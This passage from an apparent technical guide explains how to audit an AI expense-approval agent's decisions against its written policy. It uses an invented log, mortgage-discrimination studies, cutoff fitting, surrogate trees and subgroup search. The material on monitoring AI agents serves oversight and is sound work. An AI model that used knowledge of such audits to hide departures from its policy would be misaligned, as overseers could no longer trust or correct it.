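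Freedman and colleagues standardised the rates by weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together. They got 39% for men and 43% for women, and concluded that any bias was against men. That four-point lead comes almost entirely from department A, which gets a fifth of the total weight but had only 108 female applicants. Without department A, the standardised rate is about 33% for both sexes. Standardisation can give a small cell a lot of weight, so an auditor should check which cells produce the result.

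This calculation held only department equal. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, also adjusted for applicants' qualifications in four graduate programmes at the University of North Carolina. They compared two methods of adjustment, balancing the groups and analysis of covariance (a form of regression).

### Regression and the mortgage data

Regression estimates how much each recorded fact changes the chance of approval when the others stay the same. It can handle more facts than a table of bands, but it assumes the chosen equation describes how those facts affect the decision.

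US mortgage data show how much that assumption matters. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires many lenders to report every application and its outcome, and since 2018 the reports have included credit scores and other risk factors. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) analysed 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans from 2018 and 2019. They measured the percentage-point gap between the denial rates for minority applicants and non-Hispanic White applicants, whose rate was 5.3%. They controlled for credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the property's value.

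| Held equal | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Three risk factors, each as a straight line | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| The same factors in narrow bands | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Every combination of those bands | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Combinations of bands, and the lender | +2.7 | +1.6 |

Replacing straight lines with bands reduced the gap for Black applicants by a third but increased the gap for Hispanic applicants. Denials were far more common when debt payments exceeded half of income, and the largest buyers of mortgages required a credit score of 620. A straight line can't capture these thresholds because it gives every extra point of credit score the same effect on the chance of denial. An approval agent with a $500 limit has an even sharper threshold. If the auditor's regression used a straight line for the amount, some of the error would end up in the department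 estimates, and its direction would be hard to predict.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses something closer to an expected decision. Most US lenders put applications through government-backed software that recommends whether to approve them and may not use race or neighbourhood. In nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, the denial rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants. The gap was 4.3 points among applications with the same software recommendation, and 2 points when the recorded risk factors, income, loan amount, county, month and lender were also held equal. For Hispanic applicants, the three gaps were 3.1, 2 and 1 points. A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points after detailed adjustments.

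The drop from 4.3 to 2 points is relevant to approval agents because lenders may set stricter standards than the software does, and a standard that a lender applies to everyone still leads to more denials in a group that meets it less often. Suppose an agent used a $400 limit for every department instead of $500. A department that mostly requests $450 monitors would have an approval rate far below the expected one, while a department that mostly submits $30 lunches would have a rate close to the expected one, even though the agent ignored department. So a difference between observed and expected rates in one department shows that the agent breaks the rule there, but not that it takes the department into account.

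### What adjustment cannot repair

The log may lack facts that the agent saw, such as the note an employee wrote to justify a request. Suppose the invented log had kept the amounts but not the notes, and Marketing's software notes usually mentioned an urgent campaign deadline. The agent might be approving any software request up to $800 that mentions a deadline, from any department. All 100 approvals would still be over-approvals, because the written rule makes no exception for deadlines. But the auditor would describe the learned rule as "Marketing may spend up to $800" and wrongly predict that the agent would refer a $700 software request from Sales with a similar note.

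Bhutta and colleagues used race-blind software to detect facts missing from their data. Among applications that were alike on everything recorded, the software still recommended approval 1.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants. Since it couldn't use race, it must have been responding to something absent from the data, such as savings. This unexplained gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants. An auditor could run a similar test by giving the full requests, without the department field, to a separate model. If that model also approves Marketing requests more often than others with the same recorded facts, the log probably lacks something relevant, unless the notes reveal the department.

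Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants, and compared this with the lender's unexplained gap for minority applicants. Stricter lenders had larger gaps (the correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants), while the least strict had gaps near zero. In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version of the paper, they conclude that missing risk factors explain at least part of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points. This evidence is indirect and doesn't establish how much of the gap is due to unequal treatment. Researchers can also test for unequal treatment by comparing how approved loans later performed, but that test has its own problems.

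If the auditor can't recover the missing fact, they can still estimate how influential it would have to be to explain the gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculated that an omitted factor as strongly related to both denial and race as credit score is would not remove the gap for Black applicants, but one twice as strong would. An omitted factor could therefore still explain the gap, but anyone who proposes one has to argue that it matters more than credit score.

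Adding every available field to the regression doesn't solve the problem, because some fields may themselves be products of bias. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) examines New York mortgage applications from 2022, where lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of White applicants. The Black applicants had lower incomes ($143,600 against $204,500 on average) and sought to borrow a larger share of the property's value. The paper treats these differences as pathways through which structural inequality leads to denials. Controlling for them shows whether a lender treats similar applicants alike, but it leaves out any earlier discrimination that made the applicants dissimilar, so the adjusted gap does not measure the total disadvantage.

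In an expense audit, the agent may have produced a field that the auditor adjusts for. If it asks one department for extra documents and then marks the unanswered requests "incomplete", adjusting for completeness will hide the unequal treatment. A similar problem may arise in mortgage lending. Lenders often attributed unexplained denials to incomplete applications or failed verification, and Bhutta and colleagues point out that poorer service to minority applicants could be one cause. The safest fields to adjust for are those fixed before the agent acted and relevant under the written rule, such as the amount and currency. An auditor who adds others should report the results with and without them.

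The log is also limited to requests people submitted. If engineers stop asking for software after several refusals, the remaining requests may be the ones the agent readily approves, which would raise Engineering's approval rate. Bhutta and colleagues looked for such discouragement in mortgage lending by comparing the number of formal applications with the number of lenders' credit checks on prospective borrowers. They found no consistent pattern against minorities. A company could similarly compare submitted requests with abandoned drafts, if its expense system keeps them.

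Finally, some groups have no comparable requests. If only Marketing buys software for $500 to $800, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent would approve the same purchase for Sales. A regression will still produce an estimate by extending the pattern from other amounts and categories, but that estimate isn't based on any decision about such a request. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev omitted points representing fewer than 400 applications from their graphs. Few groups in a 12,000-row log would be that large, but the auditor can print the number of requests beside every rate and leave a cell blank where a group has none. Someone has to send the agent a new request to fill a blank cell.

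## At what amount does the agent stop approving?

An auditor who compares observed approval rates with expected ones can find a slice of requests where the agent departs from the written rule, but not the amount at which the agent actually stops approving. To find that amount, the auditor groups the slice's requests into narrow bins by amount and plots the approval rate in each bin.

The table gives these rates for the invented company's euro-area requests, converted to dollars. It leaves out travel, whose limit changes in week 9, and assumes that the agent is not perfectly consistent in this region. Each bin includes its upper end.

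| Amount | Requests | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $475–500 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| $500–525 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| $525–550 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| $550–575 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| $575–600 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| $600–625 | 20 | 1 | 5% |

The approval rate falls gradually as the amount rises, passing 50% at about $550. Under the written rule, it would be 100% in the first bin and 0% in all the others.

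A single bin from $500 to $600 would show 40 approvals in 80 requests, which is also what we'd expect if the agent tossed a coin for every request in that range. Narrower bins show the approval rate falling as the amount rises, but they give a less precise estimate of each rate. For 13 approvals in 20 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 43% to 82%. One bin should also end and the next begin at the written limit, since a bin from $490 to $510 would mix requests the rule allows with requests it doesn't.

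### When the agent is consistent

If an agent always approves below some amount and never above it, the cutoff must lie between the largest approved request and the smallest unapproved one. Suppose the largest software request that the agent approves for Marketing in the US is $797 and the smallest it refers is $804. The cutoff is then somewhere in that $7 gap. Cutoffs of $799, $800 and $803 fit the logged decisions equally well, though an auditor might guess $800 because people like round numbers.

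The gap shrinks as the number of requests grows. If amounts fall at random with an average spacing of *g*, the gap around the cutoff averages about 2*g*, because a long gap is more likely than a short one to contain any given point. Marketing made 100 software requests between $500 and $800, so the average spacing is $3 and the auditor can expect to locate the cutoff to within about $6.

This method fails after one stray decision. If the agent refers a $620 request because the receipt is unreadable, the smallest unapproved amount drops below the largest approved one and no cutoff separates the two groups. The auditor can set that request aside if the log records the reason. Otherwise, it's better to fit a curve that allows for some inconsistency.

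### Fitting a curve

The usual choice is the logistic curve:

*p*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp((*a* − *c*)/*w*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability that the agent approves a request for amount *a*, *c* is the cutoff, and *w* sets the width of the range where the decision is uncertain. Raising the amount by *w* dollars divides the odds of approval by about 2.7, and the approval rate falls from 90% to 10% over a range of about 4.4*w* dollars.

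The auditor chooses the *c* and *w* that make the logged decisions most probable. With *dᵢ* again 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise, this means maximising

Σ [*dᵢ* ln *p*(*aᵢ*) + (1 − *dᵢ*) ln(1 − *p*(*aᵢ*))].

The calculation uses the individual requests, so the choice of bins no longer affects the result. For the euro-area slice, it gives *c* = $550 and *w* = $20. At $500, the exponent is −50/20 = −2.5, so the probability of approval is 1/(1 + *e*^−2.5), or about 92%. The probability is 50% at $550 and 8% at $600.

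A request reveals most about the cutoff when its outcome is least certain. Each one contributes *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² to what statisticians call the information about *c*. If there are *λ* requests per dollar, spread evenly around the cutoff, the contributions add up to *λ*/*w*, which gives

standard error of *c* ≈ √(*w*/*λ*).

The invented slice has 20 requests per $25, or 0.8 per dollar, so the standard error is √(20/0.8) = $5. The 95% interval for the cutoff runs from about $540 to $560, well above the written limit of $500.

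The logistic curve assumes that the agent approves nearly all very small requests and almost no very large ones. If it also refers 5% of small requests because of missing receipts, the fit will try to account for them by making *w* too large. The auditor can avoid this by adding a ceiling *u* and a floor *l*:

*p*(*a*) = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp((*a* − *c*)/*w*))

The value of *c* is then the amount at which the rate is halfway between *u* and *l*, which may not be exactly 50%.

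A large *w* can come from combining groups with different cutoffs as well as from an agent that decides at random. The agent stops approving at $500 in most US departments and at around $550 in the euro area, so combining the two regions would produce a wide slope even if the agent were perfectly consistent in each. If *w* is so large that the approval rate barely changes with the amount, the fitted *c* has no useful meaning.

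### The same requests in euros

The written rule doesn't mention $550, but it does mention 500, and $550 equals €500 at $1.10 to the euro. When the auditor replots the slice in euros, the curve crosses one half at 500, which suggests that the agent compares the number on the request with 500 without converting it. The stated reason for approving the €480 monitor, "Within the limit of 500", fits this explanation.

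The new plot can't prove that the agent ignores the currency, because with a fixed exchange rate the two curves have the same shape. A separate $550 limit for the euro area would produce the same decisions on these requests. Requests in dollars from euro-area staff would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent that ignores the currency would usually refer a $530 request, while an agent with a $550 regional limit would usually approve it.

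A changing exchange rate would help too. If the rate moved between $1.05 and $1.15 per euro during the 12 weeks, a limit of exactly €500 would be worth anything from $525 to $575. A perfectly consistent agent would appear uncertain over that $50 range if approvals were plotted in dollars, but the plot in euros would show a clean step. The auditor can check other readings of the amount the same way, such as the price with and without tax. The version with the narrowest uncertain zone is probably closest to the figure the agent uses.

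### Searching for a jump

Economists use a related technique, regression discontinuity, to compare cases just above and just below a threshold where some treatment changes, such as students who narrowly won or narrowly missed a scholarship. The method normally requires a known threshold. *Regression discontinuity designs with unknown discontinuity points* (Porter and Yu, 2015) extends it to thresholds the researcher doesn't know, for example because a college keeps its scholarship cutoff secret.

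To apply their procedure to an approval log, an auditor would pick a candidate amount and fit one line to the decisions in a narrow window below it and another to those in a narrow window above it. The difference between the two lines at the candidate amount is the estimated jump in the approval rate. The auditor would repeat this for every candidate and take the one with the largest squared jump as the cutoff.

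Porter and Yu prove that the error in the estimated location shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* as the number of cases *n* grows. The error in the size of the jump shrinks much more slowly, so in a large sample the researcher can estimate the size as if the location were known.

This approach assumes nothing about the overall shape of the curve, so it can handle an approval rate that drifts down as amounts rise, perhaps because expensive purchases more often lack paperwork. It could also find a second limit that a single logistic curve would blur. But it is designed to find a sudden jump, and the approval rate in the euro-area slice falls only gradually. Porter and Yu's assumptions also exclude yes-or-no outcomes such as approvals, so an auditor can use their search method but can't rely on their proofs.

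The search also makes an ordinary significance test too lenient. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm at one amount chosen in advance. If the auditor tests 20 amounts whose windows don't overlap and reports the largest jump, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor would have to require the largest jump to be about 3 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96.

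Statisticians have derived a correction for the largest jump under idealised conditions, but Porter and Yu cite simulations in which the corrected test still raised false alarms far more often than its nominal rate. Porter and Yu instead use a test that measures how far the data depart from a smooth curve, and they obtain its critical values by simulation.

An auditor can also use simulation to check a jump found by searching. The auditor fits a smooth curve with no jump, draws artificial logs of decisions from it, and repeats the search on each one. The auditor then counts how often the largest jump is at least as big as the real one. If that happens in 30 of 1,000 artificial logs, the chance of finding such a jump by luck is about 3%. A test at exactly $500 needs no such correction if the auditor planned it from the written rule before looking at the decisions.

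### Staff who know the limit

All these methods need requests on both sides of the cutoff, but staff have good reason not to submit requests above it. An employee who wants a $520 chair may find one for $495 or ask the shop to split the price across two invoices. The log then has many requests just under the limit and few just over it, which economists call **bunching**.

Palguta and Pertold (2017) measured bunching in public procurement after a July 2006 reform in the Czech Republic let public bodies choose which firms could bid for contracts valued below new thresholds. The officials who ran a tender also estimated its value beforehand. Contracts piled up just below the thresholds in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods. Among the manipulated contracts, the probability that the winner was a firm able to hide its owners rose threefold.

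Bunching can bias the estimate as well as leave too little data. Regression discontinuity assumes that cases just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and the change in winners shows that these contracts weren't. In an expense log, the $495 requests may come from experienced staff who write good notes, and the $520 requests from newcomers who have never read the policy. If notes affect the agent's decisions, some of the drop in approvals at the limit will come from differences between the requesters.

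If the euro-area slice had only a quarter as many requests around $550, the standard error would double to $10 and the interval for the cutoff would widen to $530–$570. Real logs could easily have even fewer requests around $550, and the auditor may then have to submit test cases.

Requests can cluster just below a limit without any manipulation, since many shops charge $499 for reasons that have nothing to do with expense policies. Palguta and Pertold addressed this by comparing contract values before and after the reform. An auditor could similarly compare current requests with those from before the company introduced its limit.

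An auditor can also use bunching to find where staff think the limit is. If Marketing's software requests clustered just under $800, someone in the department had probably noticed that the agent approved requests below that amount.

### Do language models apply a stated number?

The fitted cutoff shows the amount at which an agent stops approving, but not whether that amount would change if the company changed the number in its policy. Recent experiments on stated thresholds suggest it might not, although none of them involved approving money.

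Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon gave each model a trivia question, the model's own answer, and a stated probability that the answer was correct, and told it to withhold the answer if this probability was below a threshold. The model only had to compare two numbers. Moon then fitted logistic curves to find the probability at which each model was equally likely to give or withhold its answer.

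When the stated threshold rose by 0.40, from 0.50 to 0.90, the effective threshold rose by only between 0.07 and 0.31 in the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 families. For the released OLMo 3 model, it rose from 0.55 to 0.68, about a third of the intended increase. The effective threshold fell in the Tulu 3 family. The OLMo 2 models' decisions hardly depended on the stated probability, so their fitted thresholds can't be interpreted.

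In a separate test, the models had to answer or abstain without being given a probability. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. If an approval agent behaved similarly, reminding it that it can refer requests would affect its approval rate far more than changing the limit.

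There are good reasons to expect a current approval agent to do better. Its model is probably much larger, and two 14-billion-parameter models responded more strongly to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. An expense amount is also a plain fact, whereas several of Moon's models relied considerably on their own confidence as well as the stated probability. When Moon removed the trivia question and left only the numbers, the models followed the threshold more closely on average. That test is Moon's closest to comparing $520 with $500, but a real request also includes a merchant, a receipt and an employee's explanation, any of which might distract the agent.

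Larger models can have a different problem, which Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found in a study of code review, *When Policies Change Probabilities*. Four AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, estimated the probability that a code change would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected it. One prompt weighted both kinds of mistake equally and included an instruction to reject at a failure probability of 50% or more. The other weighted accepting a bad change ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one. The threshold that minimises expected loss is then 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%.

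The stricter policy should have changed only the decision, because the code and the evidence were the same. Yet the reported probabilities moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. For three of the four reviewers, this shift was larger than the variation from running the same prompt twice. One reviewer, Mistral-medium-3.5, reported the threshold itself as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt contained that number, and in none of 80 matched cases when it didn't.

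Three of the four reviewers applied the threshold to their own estimates in 88–98% of cases, so their poor results came mostly from the estimates. Under the strict policy, all four reviewers' decisions cost more than rejecting every change would have. The cost fell for every reviewer when Kudum and colleagues took the estimates from the equal-cost prompt and applied the strict threshold in ordinary code. The study doesn't show whether the stated cost or the printed threshold shifted the estimates, because both changed together.

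In code review, as in expense approval, the system accepts or rejects a request under a written policy. But the code reviewer had to estimate the quantity it compared with the threshold, while an expense agent can read the amount. A similar shift seems more likely where the expense policy depends on a judgement, such as whether a merchant is "low-risk". Tightening a limit for risky merchants might then change which merchants the agent considers risky.

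### Different answers to the same request

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when the same request is repeated. They had four models assess 572 CVs seven times each against job descriptions. A program converted the assessments into scores from 0 to 100 and labelled a CV a fit if it scored at least 50. The table shows the typical spread of scores for one CV and how often a label differed from that CV's most common label.

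| Model | Standard deviation of scores | Labels that differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 5.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 1.7% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% |

JEV and Laya are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The two GPT models are ordinary language models.

Rates near the cutoff are much higher than these averages. If a CV's scores are normally distributed around 52 with GPT-6 Luna's standard deviation, about 31% of runs will put it below 50. A CV that averages 80 will almost never change label. When Ul Haq and colleagues moved the cutoff along the scale, labels changed most often where many CVs had similar scores. Bunching would have the same effect on expenses, because it puts many requests where an inconsistent agent is least predictable. In the invented euro area, an employee who requests €495 ($544.50)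 to be safe has only a 57% chance of approval.

The models in this study never applied the cutoff themselves, so every change of label came from variation in their assessments. An expense amount is the same in every run, so an agent that mainly checks the amount may decide more consistently than one that also weighs the business purpose.

Perfect repeatability doesn't guarantee a clean boundary either. Laya gave identical scores on every run, but when Ul Haq and colleagues added one line with a name or a demographic detail to a CV, 12–24% of the candidates in its top five dropped out of the top five. A similar expense agent would always give the same answer to the same $540 request, but could give a different answer if the note changed slightly. A log that records each request only once can't separate this sensitivity from randomness, so the fitted *w* includes both.

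## How are departures found that appear only in combinations?

A departure confined to one combination of department, category and region may barely change the overall approval rate of any department, category or region. To find it, the auditor has to search the combinations, but there are usually too many for the available data to cover.

The invented company's 192 slices by department, category and region average about 63 decisions each. Dividing them further by 12 weeks and 5 amount bands makes 11,520 cells with about one decision each, too few to estimate a rate. The auditor also doesn't know which facts matter, and if a slice can leave any of the five facts unspecified, there are 9 × 7 × 5 × 13 × 6 − 1 = 24,569 possible slices.

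Testing many possibilities produces false alarms, as in the search for a jump. If the agent made only random slips, an auditor who tested each of the 192 slices at the 5% level would still find about 10 (192 × 0.05 = 9.6) with a "significant" rate of disagreement.

Auditors can search the combinations by fitting a surrogate to the whole log or by looking directly for unusual subgroups. Either way, they then need to check that what they found isn't due to chance.

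### Fitting a surrogate

The usual surrogate is a shallow decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted decision. The fitting software tries every available question, such as "Is the amount at most $500?" or "Is the department Marketing?", and keeps the one that best separates approved requests from the rest. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups, down to a depth the auditor sets. A person can comfortably read about three or four levels. A rule list also predicts the decision, but uses a sequence of if-then statements.

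*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. TREPAN could query the network on new cases, but an auditor with only a log can use only the requests that staff submitted.

The standard measure of a surrogate is its **fidelity**, the share of held-out cases on which it gives the same decision as the agent. Held-out cases are left out of the fitting, because a deep enough tree could otherwise score close to 100% by memorising the log.

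High fidelity can be as misleading as high accuracy. In the 4,000 US requests from Sales, Engineering and Marketing described earlier, the agent approved everything up to $500 and, above that, only 100 Marketing software requests. A tree whose only split is whether the amount is at most $500 matches the agent on 3,900 of the 4,000 requests, a fidelity of 97.5%. But that tree is the written rule, so it gets all 100 departures wrong. An auditor should therefore compare a surrogate's fidelity with the written rule's, and also report the share of departures that the surrogate reproduces.

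It's better to fit the tree to the agent's disagreements with the rule. To study over-approvals, the auditor keeps only the requests that the rule doesn't let the agent approve, and looks for facts that distinguish the ones it approved anyway. Suppose 60 of Marketing's 400 requests above $500 were for software costing more than $800. The tree could then split the requests as follows.

| Requests above $500 | Number | Over-approved | Rate |
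|---|---|---|---|
| All three departments | 1,500 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Marketing | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Marketing software | 160 | 100 | 62.5% |
| Marketing software up to $800 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Three questions isolate the exception, and with other regions in the log a fourth would add "US".

A tree fitted to the agent's decisions could reach the same result, but its first split would have to be on the $500 limit. After that split, only 2.5 points of fidelity are left to gain, and software that stops when the gains become small may well stop there. The difference is much greater with a longer policy. If the company had a separate limit for each category in each region, the tree would have to reproduce up to 24 limits before it could describe any departure. A tree fitted to disagreements has only departures to describe, because the auditor's coded rule already accounts for the limits.

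No surrogate can match an inconsistent agent perfectly. In the euro-area slice used earlier to estimate the cutoff, the best single limit, $550, reproduces 98 of the 120 decisions, or 82%. It misses the other 22 because the agent is inconsistent near its cutoff, so adding more questions to the tree would only fit noise.

A surrogate for an audit also has to reproduce the agent's mistakes, which engineers usually don't want a surrogate to do. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) used GPT-6 Luna to teach a decision tree when a stalled warehouse robot should find a new route, wait or call a person. On 20 new layouts, the finished trees produced the right outcome in 18.3 on average, compared with 16.3 for the language model that had taught them. The method had tested the learned rules in simulation and discarded the unhelpful ones, which makes sense for a robot,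 but an auditor would want to keep them.

### Rules from inside the model

The agent may respond to something no field in the log captures, such as the tone of a note. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues inside small language models given extra training to sort texts into classes, for example spam and ordinary messages.

J-Miner translates the model's internal activity on each text into words from its vocabulary. It records which words become active, leaving out the names of the classes, and ranks them by how much more often they are active for one verdict than for the other. It then uses the top few to fit a rule to the model's verdicts. The rule is either a logical formula with at most five conditions or a scorecard that adds up a weight for each active word. The active words needn't appear in the text. In one example, "amazing" and "worse" were both active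 on a text containing neither, and on average only about 10% of activations matched a word in the text.

Across six two-class tasks, a rule with one such word reproduced 76.7% of the model's decisions on held-out texts, and a scorecard with 16 words reproduced 88.8%. Scorecards based on 16 words that literally appear in the text reproduced 71.7%. Results varied by task, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

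On the 281 held-out texts that the model had classified wrongly, the 16-word scorecards gave the same wrong answer only 66.2% of the time, compared with an overall fidelity of 89%. The lower figure is the most relevant to an audit. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the model's own, overall fidelity hardly changed (88.7%), so much of the agreement seems to arise because the model and the scorecard are both usually right. High overall fidelity is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can use the scorecard to find where an agent goes wrong.

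J-Miner also needs the model's weights, because it reads internal activity that providers normally don't share, so a company that rents its approval agent couldn't run it. Even with access, the method would need some adaptation. It was tested on models of at most a few billion parameters that return a single label, whereas an approval agent reads receipts and policy text and usually writes out its reasoning.

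### Searching for subgroups

Subgroup search looks for slices in which the rate of departures is unusually high and returns them as a ranked list. It doesn't try to reproduce all the agent's decisions. The software starts with slices defined by one condition, scores each, and then adds conditions one at a time.

The score has to reward both size and deviation. A common choice, weighted relative accuracy, is

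score = (slice size / all requests) × (rate in the slice − overall rate).

For the 1,500 over-limit requests in the table above, with an overall rate of 6.7%, "Marketing" scores (400/1,500) × (25% − 6.7%), or 4.9 points. "Marketing software" scores 6.0, and "Marketing software up to $800" scores 6.2. Half of that slice, from $500 to $650, would score only about 3.1, because it has the same rate but half as many requests. The exact exception scores highest, but by only 0.2 points, so a few errors in the log could easily change the order.

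The software prunes the search to avoid scoring thousands of hopeless slices. A slice can't hold more over-approvals than any wider slice that contains it. If the auditor wants at least 10 over-approvals and the whole Finance department has only 3, the software can skip all 34 narrower slices of Finance by category and region. It can also calculate the best score that any narrower slice could achieve, and skip those slices if that score is below the ones it has already found.

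*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which searches for large slices of the data where a model performs poorly. Slice Finder describes each slice by readable conditions, because a cluster of similar cases with no simple description is hard to act on. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, used bounds on slice sizes, errors and scores to prune candidate slices, which made an exact search feasible even for large datasets with many columns.

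The settings still limit what a search can find. The Sliceline software library allows at most four conditions per slice by default and ignores slices with fewer than 10 cases. "US, Marketing, software, $500–800" already uses all four conditions. If the exception had begun in week 9, describing it would have required a fifth, and the search could at best have returned a broader slice that included cases outside the exception.

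Scores that multiply a subgroup's deviation by its size can rank noise above a real deviation, because multiplying by size gives extra weight to the noise in large subgroups without making the estimates more reliable. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulation of two subgroups. One covered 8% of the population and really did deviate. The other covered 15% and was a random sample, so any apparent deviation in it was noise. With 30 cases in the deviating subgroup, the size-weighted score ranked the random one higher in more than 20% of trials.

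Yang and colleagues instead let the user choose a minimum size and look for the most deviant subgroup at least that big. They assume that the population divides into regions, called atoms, and that the pattern of outcomes is the same throughout each one. For the invented agent, US Marketing software between $500 and $800 is one atom and non-travel euro-area requests between $500 and $550 are another. They prove that for any minimum size, there is a most deviant subgroup made up of whole atoms plus at most one partial atom.

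This is because, if a subgroup contains only part of each of two atoms, we can add cases from one and remove the same number from the other without changing the subgroup's size. The deviation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is convex along this exchange, so it is highest at one of the two ends, where one atom is either fully included or fully excluded.

The software first fits a tree and treats its final groups as estimated atoms. It then builds a subgroup by adding or removing one atom at a time, because finding the exact best combination would be infeasible in the worst case. Yang and colleagues compared this method with four others on 19 datasets, with minimum subgroup sizes from 50 to 300 cases. In 78 of the 95 comparisons, the subgroup it found was the most deviant on held-out data. The other methods often found no subgroup that was large enough, because their scoring had already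 led them to smaller ones.

These tests used numerical outcomes such as house prices, although the proof also covers yes-or-no outcomes like over-approval. The main drawback for an auditor is that the best subgroup may be a union of unrelated atoms. With a minimum of 130 cases, the search might combine the Marketing exception with part of the euro fault. The auditor would then have to notice that the subgroup contains two different problems, so it's worth listing the atoms separately.

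### Testing on decisions the search hasn't seen

The simplest protection against false findings is to search one part of the log and test the results on another. If the auditor finds the Marketing exception in half the log, and the agent also approves all 50 matching requests in the other half, the 95% interval for its true approval rate on such requests starts at about 93%. Luck is an implausible explanation because the auditor chose the slice before looking at those 50 requests.

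The invented company's new travel limit starts in week 9, so searching the odd weeks of the log and testing on the even ones puts both versions of the agent in each half. Searching weeks 1 to 8 and testing on weeks 9 to 12 would fail because the search would include no decisions made under the new limit. Decisions from one session should also stay in the same half, since they may influence one another.

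### Correcting for the number of slices

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing unusual is going on in that slice. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets a bar for p-values that depends on how many slices the auditor tests and how many look promising. The auditor sorts the *L* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which

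*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.10 × *k*/*L*,

and reports the first *k* slices. Suppose the invented agent also makes a few random errors, and the auditor tests ten slices with these results.

| *k* | Slice | p-value | Bar: 0.01 × *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marketing software, US | below 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Sales office equipment, euro area | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Engineering software, euro area | 0.027 | 0.03 |
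| 4 | Finance software, US | 0.046 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Sales software, US | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The other five p-values are all above 0.2. The third slice is the last to meet its threshold, so the auditor reports the first three. This includes the second, even though it missed its own threshold, because the procedure reports every slice up to the last one that meets its threshold. An uncorrected 5% test would also have reported Finance software, which is a false alarm. Bonferroni, the strictest common correction, divides the 10% by the number of tests and would have reported only Marketing.

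The 10% in the formula is the **false discovery rate**, the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many audits. The guarantee requires valid p-values and only certain kinds of dependence between tests. The tests here are dependent because slices such as "Marketing" and "Marketing software" overlap.

### Partial pooling

Small slices produce the most extreme rates. If the agent over-approves 3 of 3 requests in one slice and 100 of 100 in another, both have a rate of 100%, though the evidence is far stronger for the second. Partial pooling pulls each slice's rate towards the overall rate, and pulls harder when the slice is small. A simple version is

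pooled rate = (over-approvals + *m* × overall rate) / (requests + *m*),

where *m* acts like a number of extra, average requests added to every slice. With an overall rate of 2% and *m* = 20, the slice with 3 requests gets a pooled rate of 15% and the slice with 100 gets 84%. The auditor can estimate *m* from the log. If rates differ between slices by little more than chance would produce, *m* should be large.

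Pooling gives a much more sensible ranking than raw rates, but it hides real departures in slices with few requests. An auditor with a specific reason to suspect a small slice should look at its raw counts as well.

### Decoys

Another way to find out how large a difference luck can produce is to create meaningless slices. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested this with a procedure called JANUS. For each yes-or-no property on a fixed list, JANUS calculates the difference in error rate between the cases with the property and those without. It then shuffles the yes and no labels at random across cases. The shuffled properties are the **decoys**, and any difference they show is due to chance.

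JANUS uses the decoys to set how large a difference a real slice must show. Suppose an auditor has 192 real slices and 1,920 decoys, and that 8 slices and 20 decoys differ by at least 30 points. Because there are ten times as many decoys as slices, about 2 of the 8 slices (25%) may have reached that difference by chance. If 5 slices and 4 decoys differ by at least 40 points, the estimate falls to 0.4 of 5, or 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. It then checks the remaining slices on held-out cases, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

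Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten candidate properties. Five were versions of the long chain, so they pointed to a single problem. The sixth was that the needed rows were near the ends of their tables, where the error rate was lower.

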